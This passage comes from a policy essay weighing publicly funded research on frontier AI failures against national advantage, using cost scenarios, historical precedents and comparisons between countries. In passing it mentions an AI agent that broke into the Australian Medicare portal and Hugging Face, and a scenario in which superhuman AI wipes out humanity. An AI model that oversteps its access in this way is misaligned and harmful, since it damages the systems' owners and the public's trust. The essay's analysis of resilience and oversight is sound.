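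A programme that breaks even may still be a worse use of the money than other research. Fortune (2025) cites a congressional committee's figure of 25% to 40% for the annual return on federally funded research. To match that, the $10 billion programme would have to save $2.5 billion to $4 billion a year, which means preventing at least a quarter of the $10 billion in yearly losses. Preventing a tenth might cover the programme's cost, but it would save only $1 billion a year.

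### Benefits beyond fewer failures

Counting only losses leaves out the benefits missed by people who avoid AI because it is unreliable. If better knowledge each year prevented $1 billion in losses and allowed another $1 billion of worthwhile use, the programme would break even in five years instead of ten. The evidence that ignorance holds back ordinary firms is weak, so most of that extra billion would probably have to come from hospitals, armed forces and other places where mistakes can do serious harm.

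Catastrophes would change the calculation far more. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers two ways AI could kill everyone (Gilson, 2026). Somebody could use it to create a lethal virus, or a superhuman AI could wipe people out itself. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones models how much a society should spend to lower such risks. In most of his cases, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, or about 90 times what the federal government spends on AI research. Jones told Gilson he could not give an exact figure.

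A $10 billion programme that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would cover its cost in expectation. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the programme. Preventing an engineered pandemic would also benefit every country, including those that paid nothing, so it is a good reason to spend the money even though it gives little reason to expect a national lead in AI.

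### Jackson's argument about endurance

Jackson, a senior scientist at RAND, connects AI failures with national advantage more directly. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complicated system, two small failures can combine in a way that no designer imagined. One might start a fire while the other silences the alarm. If the parts also depend closely on each other and events move fast, the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that such systems will have some accidents whatever safety devices people add.

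AI agents act quickly, and companies are connecting them to systems that were already complicated. Jackson therefore expects accidents to become a regular part of using AI. He cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson takes the idea of a marathon of diffusion from Ding's paper for RAND but judges the winner by net benefit, meaning a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption, added up over the years. By this measure, a country that gets advanced AI later can win if it keeps more of what it gains. Jackson points out that American and Chinese government strategies both include work on AI risks but do not treat managing those risks well as a major source of national advantage.

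His four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits to the world. They differ in how much damage it does, which he compares to fire.

- With occasional small fires, most incidents stay inside one firm and the benefits are far larger than the costs.
- With bigger or more frequent fires, incidents cause lasting disruption and use up most of the benefits.
- In a wildfire, damage spreads across industries and borders, and the costs are slightly larger than the benefits.
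- In a firestorm, the costs are near catastrophic and far exceed the benefits, though humanity survives.

Jackson gives no probabilities. He thinks the small fires are probably the best anyone can hope for, given that incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them.

He then compares the winner of the race to build advanced AI with a runner-up that gets the technology later but whose costs are 5% lower. He graphs this comparison for the two middle scenarios, without numbers. With the bigger fires, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the wildfire, the winner loses more every year while the runner-up slowly gains.

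### What a five-year head start is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on the cost of failures. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI once they have it, but the runner-up starts five years after the leader. If the leader's costs are 97 a year, it nets 3 a year and is 15 ahead when the runner-up starts. The runner-up's costs are 5% lower, at 92.15, so it gains 4.85 a year on the leader and catches up in about three years, roughly eight years after the leader began.

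| Leader's costs per year | Leader's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | Years from the leader's start until the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 405 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 |
| 97 | 3 | 7.85 | 8 |

When costs are 20, the runner-up starts 400 behind and gains only 1 a year, so in practice it never catches up. Even if it halved its costs, it would need 45 years, and with no accidents it would need 25.

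The wildfire result is more fragile than it looks on the graph. If the leader's costs are 103, it loses 3 a year, and the runner-up, whose costs are 5% lower, gains 2.15. But a 5% saving turns a loss into a gain only if the leader's costs are between 100 and about 105. Jackson also notes that the leader's accidents may hurt the runner-up while it is still waiting for the technology. If they cost it 10 a year for five years, it would then need about 23 years to break even. It is also unclear why the leader would keep using something that loses it money every year. One possible reason is that the firms that use AI keep the profits while other people bear much of the damage.

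The CrowdStrike failure gives a rough idea of which part of the table applies today. If AI were worth 1% of GDP to the United States, or about $300 billion a year, costs equal to 97% of the benefits would match about 58 CrowdStrike failures a year, more than one a week. Costs equal to 20% would match about one a month. Jackson's scenarios also count fraud, unrest and lost jobs, which are harder to add up, but AI failures on that scale would be hard to miss. For now, a head start is probably worth much more than a small advantage in safety.

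A research programme can therefore pay for itself many times over and barely change which country leads. If yearly costs were $60 billion, or 20% of the benefits, a $10 billion programme that cut those costs by 5% would save $3 billion a year and break even in a little over three years. But a runner-up that relied on the programme to overtake the leader would need four centuries to do so.

### How far the assumptions hold

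The example gives both countries the same benefits, which favors the runner-up because measures that prevent accidents can also make AI less useful. Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions slows the agent down, and Jackson acknowledges that keeping a manual way to run a power grid costs money. A runner-up whose benefits are also 5% lower never catches up when the leader's costs are 97, and a 1% difference is enough to keep it behind forever when those costs are 20.

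Jackson says he keeps costs constant for simplicity. A leader that loses nearly all its gains to accidents has a strong reason to copy whatever its rival does better, and in the table's fastest case it has about three years to do so before its rival overtakes it. But the runner-up can watch the leader's mistakes for five years without bearing the losses. Its advantage might then be much larger than 5%, even if its government had funded no research.

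The example also adds up yearly gains as if they never grew. Jackson sets aside futures in which the first country to build advanced AI gains a huge and lasting advantage, but even a milder advantage changes the result. If each country's benefits and costs grow by 10% a year from the day it starts, the runner-up always operates at about 62% of the leader's scale. It then overtakes the leader only if the leader's costs are more than about 92% of the leader's benefits, so every row of the table except the last changes to "never".

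This growth matters most to a country that builds its own models. METR estimates that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, which suggests that a lead in building models can help a country extend that lead. A country that buys the newest models from abroad can start with better technology than the leader did, so it may avoid much of the handicap of starting later.

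Buying late also avoids development costs. Jackson notes that American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which someone has to earn back. In the case where the leader's costs are 20, suppose the leader still owes 300 for development when a debt-free runner-up starts. The leader's lead then shrinks from 400 to 100, and the runner-up's wait to catch up falls from 405 years to 105. Most of this gain comes from not having to pay to develop the models, and very little comes from having fewer accidents.

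### Resilience without frontier research

Jackson's paper is about resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and a country can get much of that without understanding frontier models. A firm can cap how many orders for parts an agent may place in an hour, basing the cap on how many parts it normally buys, without knowing how the neural network works. It can also limit which systems the agent can reach and keep a switch to stop it. Someone who lets an agent manage her money can keep a second bank account that the agent can't access. Fire chiefs and emergency managers can practise what they would do if a faulty agent brought down their communications.

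Jackson himself says that a durable strategy depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them. He adds that most of these measures work even if nobody can tell who or what caused an incident. Deanna Lee, the host of a RAND podcast, similarly said when introducing the security researcher Michael Mazarr that the countries that do best may be those most able to absorb AI's shocks, not necessarily those with the best models.

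Some of Jackson's proposals need deeper knowledge of AI systems. He wants operators of power and telephone networks to be able to work out quickly what went wrong after an AI incident. He also wants data centre operators, who run many customers' systems at once, to be able to find the one that is misbehaving instead of switching off the whole building. Research on how agents fail would help with both, as would government tests that showed utilities which models are easy to hijack. But if a country has $10 billion to spend on reducing the cost of AI failures, Jackson's argument supports spending it on backup systems and emergency exercises at least as much as on interpretability.

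Companies already have some reason to pay for resilience, since an outage costs them sales. But a careful firm can still suffer when a careless supplier fails. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses would underinvest in protection for this reason, and suggested that companies form coalitions. He thinks regional or national governments could also take the lead. So there is a case for public action on resilience even if private research is finding out everything people need to know about the models.

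### One accident that costs the lead

A country could also fall behind because of a single accident, rather than through steady losses. In testimony to Congress in 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, warned that a major AI-related accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead". He compared this to how nuclear accidents had set back acceptance of nuclear power. On this view, the reaction of frightened voters, customers and officials may matter more than the damage from the accident itself.

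This would close the gap much faster than Jackson's small difference in costs. When the leader's costs are 20, a runner-up with 5% lower costs needs 400 years to catch up. If an accident made the leader stop using AI while the runner-up carried on, the gap would close in about five years. If the accident halved the leader's use, along with its benefits and costs, the gap would close in about ten years.

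Preventing an accident like that could easily justify the research. If AI brings the United States a net benefit of $240 billion a year, a five-year halt would cost $1.2 trillion. A $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of the halt by a little less than one percentage point. We can only guess whether research on frontier models would lower it that much, but this requires far less than preventing a tenth of all AI losses for ten years.

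The argument about national leadership also requires the public to react strongly to an accident, and more strongly in the leading country than elsewhere. An accident in America that frightened people in Europe and China just as much might slow every country down without changing which one leads. The incidents of 2026, including the break-ins at the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face, embarrassed OpenAI without putting people off AI in general. But they killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a fatal accident.

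Some of the backlash would be about where companies build data centres or who loses a job, and knowing more about how models fail would not calm those disputes. Jackson mentions an Indianapolis politician who said that someone had fired shots at his home after a vote on a data centre.

After a serious accident, though, a government that could explain what had happened would have a better chance of preventing an overreaction. Jackson argues that the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 damaged Americans' trust in their government, and that mishandling an AI incident could similarly set back a country's AI efforts. He wants a credible investigation as well as a quick rescue. Officials who had never tested a frontier model would probably have to rely on the company that built it to explain why it failed, and the public would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

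## What happened with aircraft, chips, nuclear power and electrical goods

It is too early to tell whether public research on frontier AI is worthwhile, but earlier efforts to study new technologies have decades of results to judge. Somebody paid to find out how well aircraft, computer chips, nuclear power and electrical goods worked and where they failed. The questions in each case are who paid, whether firms got the knowledge, whether the technology came into wide use, and whether that would have happened anyway.

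### Aircraft

Americans flew the first powered aeroplane in 1903, but the United States lost its lead within about ten years. Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915 because the country was lagging behind other powers, according to NASA's *110 Years Ago*. NASA notes elsewhere that when the First World War began, France reportedly had 1,400 aircraft, Germany 1,000, Russia 800 and the United States 23. European governments had both funded research and bought planes, so the gap does not show what research alone achieved.

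The NACA began with $5,000 a year and no laboratory. One of its first successes was to help settle a patent dispute. The company that owned the Wright brothers' patent wanted $10,000 a year from other manufacturers, and in 1917 the committee proposed that all the companies license their patents to one another (Roland 1985, *Model Research*). This helped the industry but didn't add to knowledge of flight. It is therefore a good precedent for the agreements between AI developers that Frazier and Rozenshtein want the president to arrange, but a weaker one for research grants.

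Equipment later became the NACA's great strength. In 1927 its laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, began using a wind tunnel 20 feet across, the largest in the world, which could hold a full-size engine and propeller. Local power stations couldn't supply the 2,000 horsepower the tunnel needed, so the engineers used two diesel engines from navy submarines.

At a conference in 1926, people from the industry and the armed forces had asked the NACA whether a cowling, or engine cover, could reduce drag without making the engine overheat. Many planes had radial engines, whose cylinders stick out around the shaft like spokes. The cylinders were cooled by the wind but caused a lot of drag.

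Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, describes how the engineers tested ten arrangements, from no cowling to one that enclosed the whole engine. At first the full cowling made some cylinders far too hot. The engineers changed the openings where air entered and left, and added plates to guide it over the hottest parts. The engine then stayed about as cool as a bare one, and the full cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional design. The NACA published the result in November 1928.

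The table gives the speeds of three planes in miles per hour.

| Aircraft | Before | With the NACA cowling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtiss Hawk AT-5A | 118 | 137 | 16% |
| Lockheed Air Express | 157 | 177 | 13% |
| Martin B-10 bomber | 195 | 225 | 15% |

These gains are larger than they look, because the power a plane needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. To fly 16% faster on the same engine, a plane needs about 36% less drag at any given speed (1 − 1/1.16³). The B-10 had also already been using a rival British cowling, the Townend ring, so its gain came on top of whatever the ring had achieved.

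The NACA told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 per plane and could save the industry more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given the committee in total. That was the agency's own estimate, and Hansen thinks its publicists claimed too much. Engineers had to adapt the cowling to each type of plane, and the $25 presumably did not cover that work.

The engineers got these results without fully understanding them. They changed one thing at a time and measured the effect, and did not begin a more analytical study of the causes until around 1934. By then most new American airliners and bombers had the cowling. The engineers' early work resembled AI evaluation more than interpretability, and it was enough for the cowling to be widely adopted.

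But test results may not apply to a new situation. When the engineers put cowlings on a three-engined Fokker, the nose engine improved as expected, but the two under the wings did not improve at all. They had to test 21 engine positions to find the best one, which was directly in line with the wing.

The NACA also gave designers a catalogue of wing shapes. In *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*, Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton (1933) reported tests of a family of shapes that differed mainly in curvature and thickness. Each shape had a number that described it. In NACA 2415, the 2 means that the wing's curve rises to 2% of its width from front to back, the 4 that the curve peaks 40% of the way back, and the 15 that the wing's thickness is 15% of that width. NASA explains that an engineer could look up how each shape performed and choose one to suit the plane. Buyers of AI have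 nothing as good, but a public table of how models perform on different jobs would serve a similar purpose.

Foreigners could read the catalogue too. Germany's Focke-Wulf 190, one of the best fighters of the Second World War, used a wing section from a later NACA family. But the committee sent its findings on engine position in confidence to the army, the navy and American manufacturers, and Hansen says this helped give American designers a lead of several months over European companies. The clearest national advantage therefore came from results the NACA kept confidential, while its most widely useful work gave the country little advantage over others.

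Roland concludes that the evidence cannot settle how much of America's later success in aviation was due to the NACA. The manufacturers and military services that relied on the committee had good reason to praise it in public, since criticism might have cost it money or made it less willing to help them. Roland admits to the opposite bias, having been more alert to the committee's failings than its virtues. Its worst failing was missing the jet engine. Because the NACA had superb wind tunnels, its engineers concentrated on problems that wind tunnels could solve, while inventors in Britain and Germany worked on jets.

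Some kind of cowling would have come anyway, since crude ones were already in limited use and the Townend ring appeared at about the same time. But the ring came from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also a public body, so it does little to support leaving research to the market. Without any government laboratory, manufacturers would probably have developed a good cowling later, because they had no wind tunnel that could test a full-size engine.

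Government also provided customers. In *American Airmail as an Analogy for Commercial Space*, Bugos credits both airmail subsidies and the NACA for the industry's growth. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, traces many improvements in aircraft to government-supported research, but this includes military programmes as well as public laboratories. Of the four precedents, aircraft best supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument, though it is impossible to say how well the research would have worked without government orders.

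### Chips

Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales in the mid-1980s. In 1987 an advisory board to the Pentagon warned that this could threaten national security, and American chip makers set up Sematech, a research consortium that soon had 14 members. The Defense Department agreed to pay half of the consortium's $200 million yearly budget, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003). Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the programme as a precedent for what Congress could do about AI.

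Under the original rules, each member paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the industry's half of the budget. The largest companies therefore paid up to $15 million a year for a share in research costing $200 million a year, which was good value if the research was useful to them.

About 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. It paid suppliers to improve their chip-making machines, and the machines became more reliable. Knowledge from the research reached the firms that needed it because they had helped choose the projects. Members could also get new equipment six to nine months before other companies, according to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*.

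American chip companies regained the lead in world sales in 1993. Many people in the industry give Sematech some of the credit, but the United States had also made a trade agreement with Japan in 1986, Intel was doing very well with microprocessors, and South Korean firms were taking the memory chip market from Japanese ones. Sematech started slowly and kept changing its focus until 1992, so it had little time to affect the outcome.

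Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, examined the narrower question of whether Sematech raised or lowered its members' research spending. Spending should have risen if Sematech committed members to research they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it mainly saved them from duplicating each other's research. Irwin and Klenow found that it fell. The drop was about 1.5% of sales in the estimate that gives large companies more weight, or $15 million a year for a company with $1 billion in annual chip sales.

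They concluded that members were mostly sharing research and needed no subsidy to do it, since sharing saved them money. Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found errors in the published results. When they weighted all companies equally, the fall in members' spending almost disappeared. Adding more companies and years made the estimates even less certain, though on the whole they still suggested that members had spent somewhat less.

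Spending could fall without the country learning less. Suppose 14 companies each plan to spend $10 million studying the same fault in the same machine. If they share one $10 million study instead, they spend $130 million less and learn just as much.

Sharing research can also make companies spend more on it, as an example based on Flamm and Wang's argument shows. Two companies each need to do preliminary research costing 60 before they can develop their own product for another 30, and each product would earn 80. A company working alone would spend 90 to earn 80, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 30 on it and 30 on its own product, so both go ahead. Their total spending on research and development rises from nothing to 120. A consortium of AI developers might have the same effect if its members shared preliminary research on how to make AI agents dependable.

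When federal funding for Sematech ended in fiscal 1996, its members kept paying and paid more than before, which is the best evidence that it was useful. This also supports the market-only view, because it shows that competitors will fund joint research without public money once they have seen it work. They might not have started without public money, however. Three members had left in 1992, and a company that doubted the idea in 1987 had much less to lose when the government was paying half.

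Rivals can copy a way of organising research almost as easily as they can read its results. Sematech's founders partly copied Japanese research projects of the 1970s, and in the 1990s the Japanese formed new consortia influenced by Sematech. Sematech turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the United States, but by the end of the 1990s it had five foreign members.

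Sematech is a precedent for leadership in building a technology. Because chips already had plenty of buyers, it provides little evidence about whether better knowledge persuades hesitant people to use a technology.

### Nuclear power

Few technologies have started with as much government knowledge as nuclear power. The American government built the first reactors as part of its wartime bomb project. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission ran national laboratories that designed reactors and studied how they failed. In 1954 its engineers deliberately destroyed a small reactor in Idaho to see what would happen if the reaction ran out of control.

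The knowledge reached industry, and for a while companies deployed the technology. The navy's reactor programme supplied the design for the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Electricity companies ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and ordered almost no new ones for decades afterwards.

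Cost was a large part of the reason. Reactors that American companies began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than the companies had expected. Orders had therefore collapsed before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the decline.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows how knowledge can exist without reaching the people who need it. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half the reactor's core melted. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The Ohio reactor was running at low power, and no harm followed. An engineer at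 the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

The accident released little radiation, but it increased public distrust, as did the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission had already damaged its credibility. It was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and critics found that it had played down its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling. Congress split up the commission in 1974 to separate the two roles. A government that knows a lot about a technology can still fail to reassure people if they think it is promoting it.

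American reactors became much more dependable after 1979. Their owners set up a private institute to inspect plants and pass on lessons from mistakes, while a federal regulator also oversaw the plants. Around 1980 the average plant produced less than 60% of the electricity it could have made running at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%. New reactors were still too expensive, so companies did not go back to building them, which suggests that unreliability had not been the main obstacle.

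Meanwhile France built more than 50 reactors, most of them in the 15 years or so after 1974, starting with designs licensed from the American company Westinghouse. By 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about a fifth in the United States. France had a strong atomic research programme of its own, so it understood the technology. But it came to rely on reactors most even though the United States had led in understanding them. Having a single state-owned electricity company that built the same few designs repeatedly seems to have mattered more than that lead.

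### Electrical goods

At a NACA meeting in June 1916, Howard Coffin, an engineer from the car industry, complained about the wiring in aircraft. In a remark that Roland notes got the only laugh in the transcript, he said nobody would build a $500 garage without having insurers check the wiring, yet people would spend $10,000 on a plane and risk their lives in it without caring about the wiring.

Coffin could take the garage for granted because insurers had built a system for testing electrical goods. Electric light was spreading through American cities in the 1890s, and bad wiring was starting fires. In 1893 insurers had William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspect the wiring at the Chicago world's fair. The next year, with their support, he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers sent in products, and the laboratory listed those that passed.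 It later labeled approved goods and sent inspectors into factories to check that products still matched the sample it had tested.

Electrical safety testing is the best precedent for the market-only view. No state research programme paid for the tests, any shopper who recognised the label could tell which goods had passed, and Americans bought electrical goods in huge numbers. They might have bought nearly as many without the label, because electric light was so obviously useful, but there would have been more house fires.

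The system worked partly because fires were common and most were small enough for an insurer to survive. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, and a badly made socket starts a fire in one house in 1,000 each year, at an average cost of $500. The insurer pays for 100 fires a year, or $50,000, so it would willingly spend a few hundred dollars testing sockets. It would also see within a year or two whether testing had reduced the number of fires.

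An investigator could often find the burnt socket that had caused a fire, and engineers already knew why wires overheat. The heat produced in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A tester could run too much current through a sample and measure its temperature. Decades of earlier science had established that physics, so the insurers had to pay only for applying it.

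The laboratory came to depend largely on manufacturers' fees for its income, which might have tempted it to be lenient, but the insurers who backed it would have had to pay for the resulting fires. A socket also didn't change after it passed, and an inspector could notice if the factory altered the design.

None of this would have worked for nuclear reactors. A 1975 federal study estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, an insurer would wait 200 years on average for its first claim. American power reactors had run for only about 500 combined years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The study's estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melting in that time, so either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident was not enough to tell which. When the industry began, private insurers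 offered at most $60 million of cover per plant. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited what owners could owe beyond that.

Even electrical goods depended partly on government. Cities wrote electrical codes into law, which gave builders a reason to use approved products regardless of what their insurers required. By 1930, about two-thirds of American homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. This was because farms were too far apart for companies to profit from running lines to them, not because farmers distrusted electrical goods. Most farms got electricity only after the federal government began lending money for the lines in 1935.

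### How far the precedents fit AI

The NACA could help manufacturers because it had a wind tunnel that none of them could match. In frontier AI, the companies have the best equipment, and a public laboratory has to ask them for access.

Sematech is a closer match, because its members already owned the factories and the government paid for part of the work they did together. Kraprayoon proposes a similar research consortium for AI. But Sematech's members agreed on the problem, since they were all losing sales to the same foreign rivals and buying machines from the same suppliers. Leading AI developers mostly compete with one another and may not agree on what to study. They might find it easiest to pay for better tests together, since they all need tests and few of them sell any.

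AI also changes much faster than aircraft did. The NACA took two and a half years to publish an answer to the question about cowlings, and the answer was still useful a decade later because engines had changed little. Developers now release dozens of frontier models in that time, so a catalogue of 78 models would be out of date before anyone finished it. Researchers could still use the NACA's method by keeping a fixed set of private tasks, changing one condition at a time and running every new model through them within days of its release.

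Insurers could probably do for some AI products what they did for sockets. A bookkeeping agent that pays the wrong invoice causes small, frequent losses that show up when the accounts don't balance. But the cause may be harder to find than a fault in a socket, and a developer can change the model overnight without submitting a new sample for testing. A label would have to apply to one version of a model and expire when the developer replaced it. For an AI failure that might happen once in decades and cost billions, insurers are in much the same position as they were with reactors in 1957, and they are already asking to exclude AI from their policies.

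The history of nuclear power suggests two inexpensive steps for governments. The first is to make sure that news of a near miss at one company quickly reaches everyone who runs a similar system. The reactor designer failed to spread the news after the near miss in 1977, and OpenAI was slow to do so after its agent broke into the Medicare portal. The second is to keep the people who test the technology separate from the people who promote it. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, and in 2026 the centre was reporting informally to the White House.

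## What the United States, Britain and China show

If a country can lead in AI only when its government understands frontier systems, the countries that build the best models or use AI most widely should have the best-informed governments. Comparing countries is a rough way to check this. The United States, Britain and China approach AI very differently, while Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) use it heavily without building frontier models.

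Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) totals private investment in AI companies. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, with figures for China in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and for Britain in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published some of Microsoft's newer results in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The Chinese government's own count, which is much higher, appears in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises independent assessments of the gap between American and Chinese models.

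| Country | Best model, mid-2026 | Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) | Public testing capacity | People using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The most capable (Prabhakar and colleagues) | $285.9bn (2025) | CAISSI, $10m a year (ABC News, 2026) | 33% (April–June 2026, Al Bayan) |
| Britain | No British-owned frontier developer | $5.9bn (2025) | UK AISI, about $80m a year (ABC News, 2026) | 42.2% (January–March 2026, Microsoft) |
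| China | 3 to 8 months behind the best American models (Prabhakar and colleagues) | $12.4bn (2025) | Several bodies without a common budget | 16.3% (July–December 2025, Microsoft); over 50% (June 2026, Xinhua) |
| Singapore | None at the frontier | $1.8bn (2025) | A safety institute at a university | 64.3% (April–June 2026, Al Bayan) |
| UAE | None at the frontier | $4.2bn (2013–25 in total) | Not a founding member of the 2024 international network of testing institutes | 73.3% (April–June 2026, Al Bayan) |

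The British and American usage figures are from different quarters. In the first quarter of 2026 the American figure was 31.3%, which put Britain about 11 points ahead.

### A leading builder with a small testing centre

The United States is the hardest case for Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument. Its companies build the best models, although its testing centre has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre also cannot have created the American lead, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the centre existed.

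Private investment is a more obvious explanation. In 2025 American AI companies attracted 23 times as much of it as Chinese ones and 48 times as much as British ones. Federal contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investors put in 14 times that amount in 2025 alone.

CAISI's $10 million budget understates what American officials can find out about AI, because the National Security Agency, the national laboratories and DARPA also study it with separate funding. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI expects government testers to be useful, though it may also hope that a federal centre would head off stricter rules.

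The United States does much less well in the use of AI, ranking 24th in Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 and 21st in early 2026. Microsoft concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide use. Defenders of public research could attribute the low ranking to a gap between how well the country builds models and how well it understands them, but something else must be limiting use in at least some countries. Germany and Denmark had almost the same share of users as the United States in early 2026, and neither builds frontier models.

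### Britain tests what others build

Britain has more testing capacity and far less industry. In 2025, 172 British AI firms received funding for the first time, compared with 161 in China, but no British-owned company can spend billions of dollars training a model. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014. People trained at British universities therefore help to maintain an American lead.

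Britain had the eighth-highest share of AI users in early 2026. This seems to be better evidence for the defenders, but if UK AISI has made the British readier to use AI, the effect is too small to see in these numbers. The seven countries ahead of Britain included Norway, Ireland, Spain and New Zealand, none of which has a testing institute near the size of UK AISI. Britain's share hasn't grown unusually fast either, rising by 5.8 percentage points from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 5.0 in the United States, 6.7 in Ireland and 6.9 in France.

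This is because UK AISI tests models that people use all over the world, not because of the quality of its work. When a developer fixes a fault that British testers found, a bank in Dublin gets the improved model on the same day as a bank in London.

### Heavy users that build no frontier models

If leadership means wide use, the UAE and Singapore are ahead of every other country. Wealth is part of the reason. Stanford HAI finds that AI use rises strongly with a country's GDP per person, though the UAE and Singapore both use more than their income would predict.

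Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to early government action. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and adopted a strategy for nine sectors of the economy. Its residents had already encountered AI in public services when chatbots arrived. Microsoft also cites public trust in AI. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

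Trust may help explain AI use in the UAE, but it cannot account for the gap between the United States and France. In the same survey, Western Europe's average for trust was also 32%, yet France, Ireland and Norway all use AI far more than the United States.

Singapore's government has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, or about S$33 (US$25) a year for each of its six million people. The American government's $3.3 billion for AI research comes to about $10 a person. The two sums pay for different things, but Singapore is clearly not leaving AI to the market. It has set aside a further S$150 million to help get computing power to businesses, and it wants 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. This is closer to the training that Ding found behind earlier industrial revolutions than to research on why frontier models fail.

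Both countries are some evidence against the claim that a country can lead in AI only if its government understands frontier systems. But their people mostly use foreign models, and they benefit from tests that foreign developers and governments paid for. They show that a country can do without much of its own research on frontier models, but not that it would do as well if nobody did the research.

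South Korea is more informative than either because its use of AI changed quickly. In the first half of 2025, it had slightly fewer users, relative to population, than the United States (25.9% against 26.3%). A year later it was ahead, at 40.6% against 33%. Microsoft attributes the rise to new government policies, a craze for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT, and AI models' much better Korean. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

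The improvement in Korean supports the view that market competition is enough, because an American company made its product more useful and Koreans bought it. But South Korea also opened a public AI safety institute in November 2024, shortly before the surge in users. The institute probably had little to do with the cartoons or exam scores, but a table that recorded only institutes and users would make it look like a great success.

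### China's plan for wide use

The Chinese government steers AI more openly than the American or British government does. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, is mainly about using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for take-up of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are imprecise because almost any device with a model in it could count as a smart device.

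JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage. It describes China as betting on cheap models that are good enough, on exports, and on putting AI into factories and machines.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese approach is working in industry. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). China also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though many industrial robots do repetitive work without anything like a frontier model.

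China also spends more than the table suggests, because the table's private investment figures exclude government guidance funds, which the state sets up and which seek to make money while serving official priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in March 2025 the government announced a $138 billion venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Even if the guidance funds had spent all $184 billion in 2025, China's total would have been about $196 billion, still well below American private investment that year.

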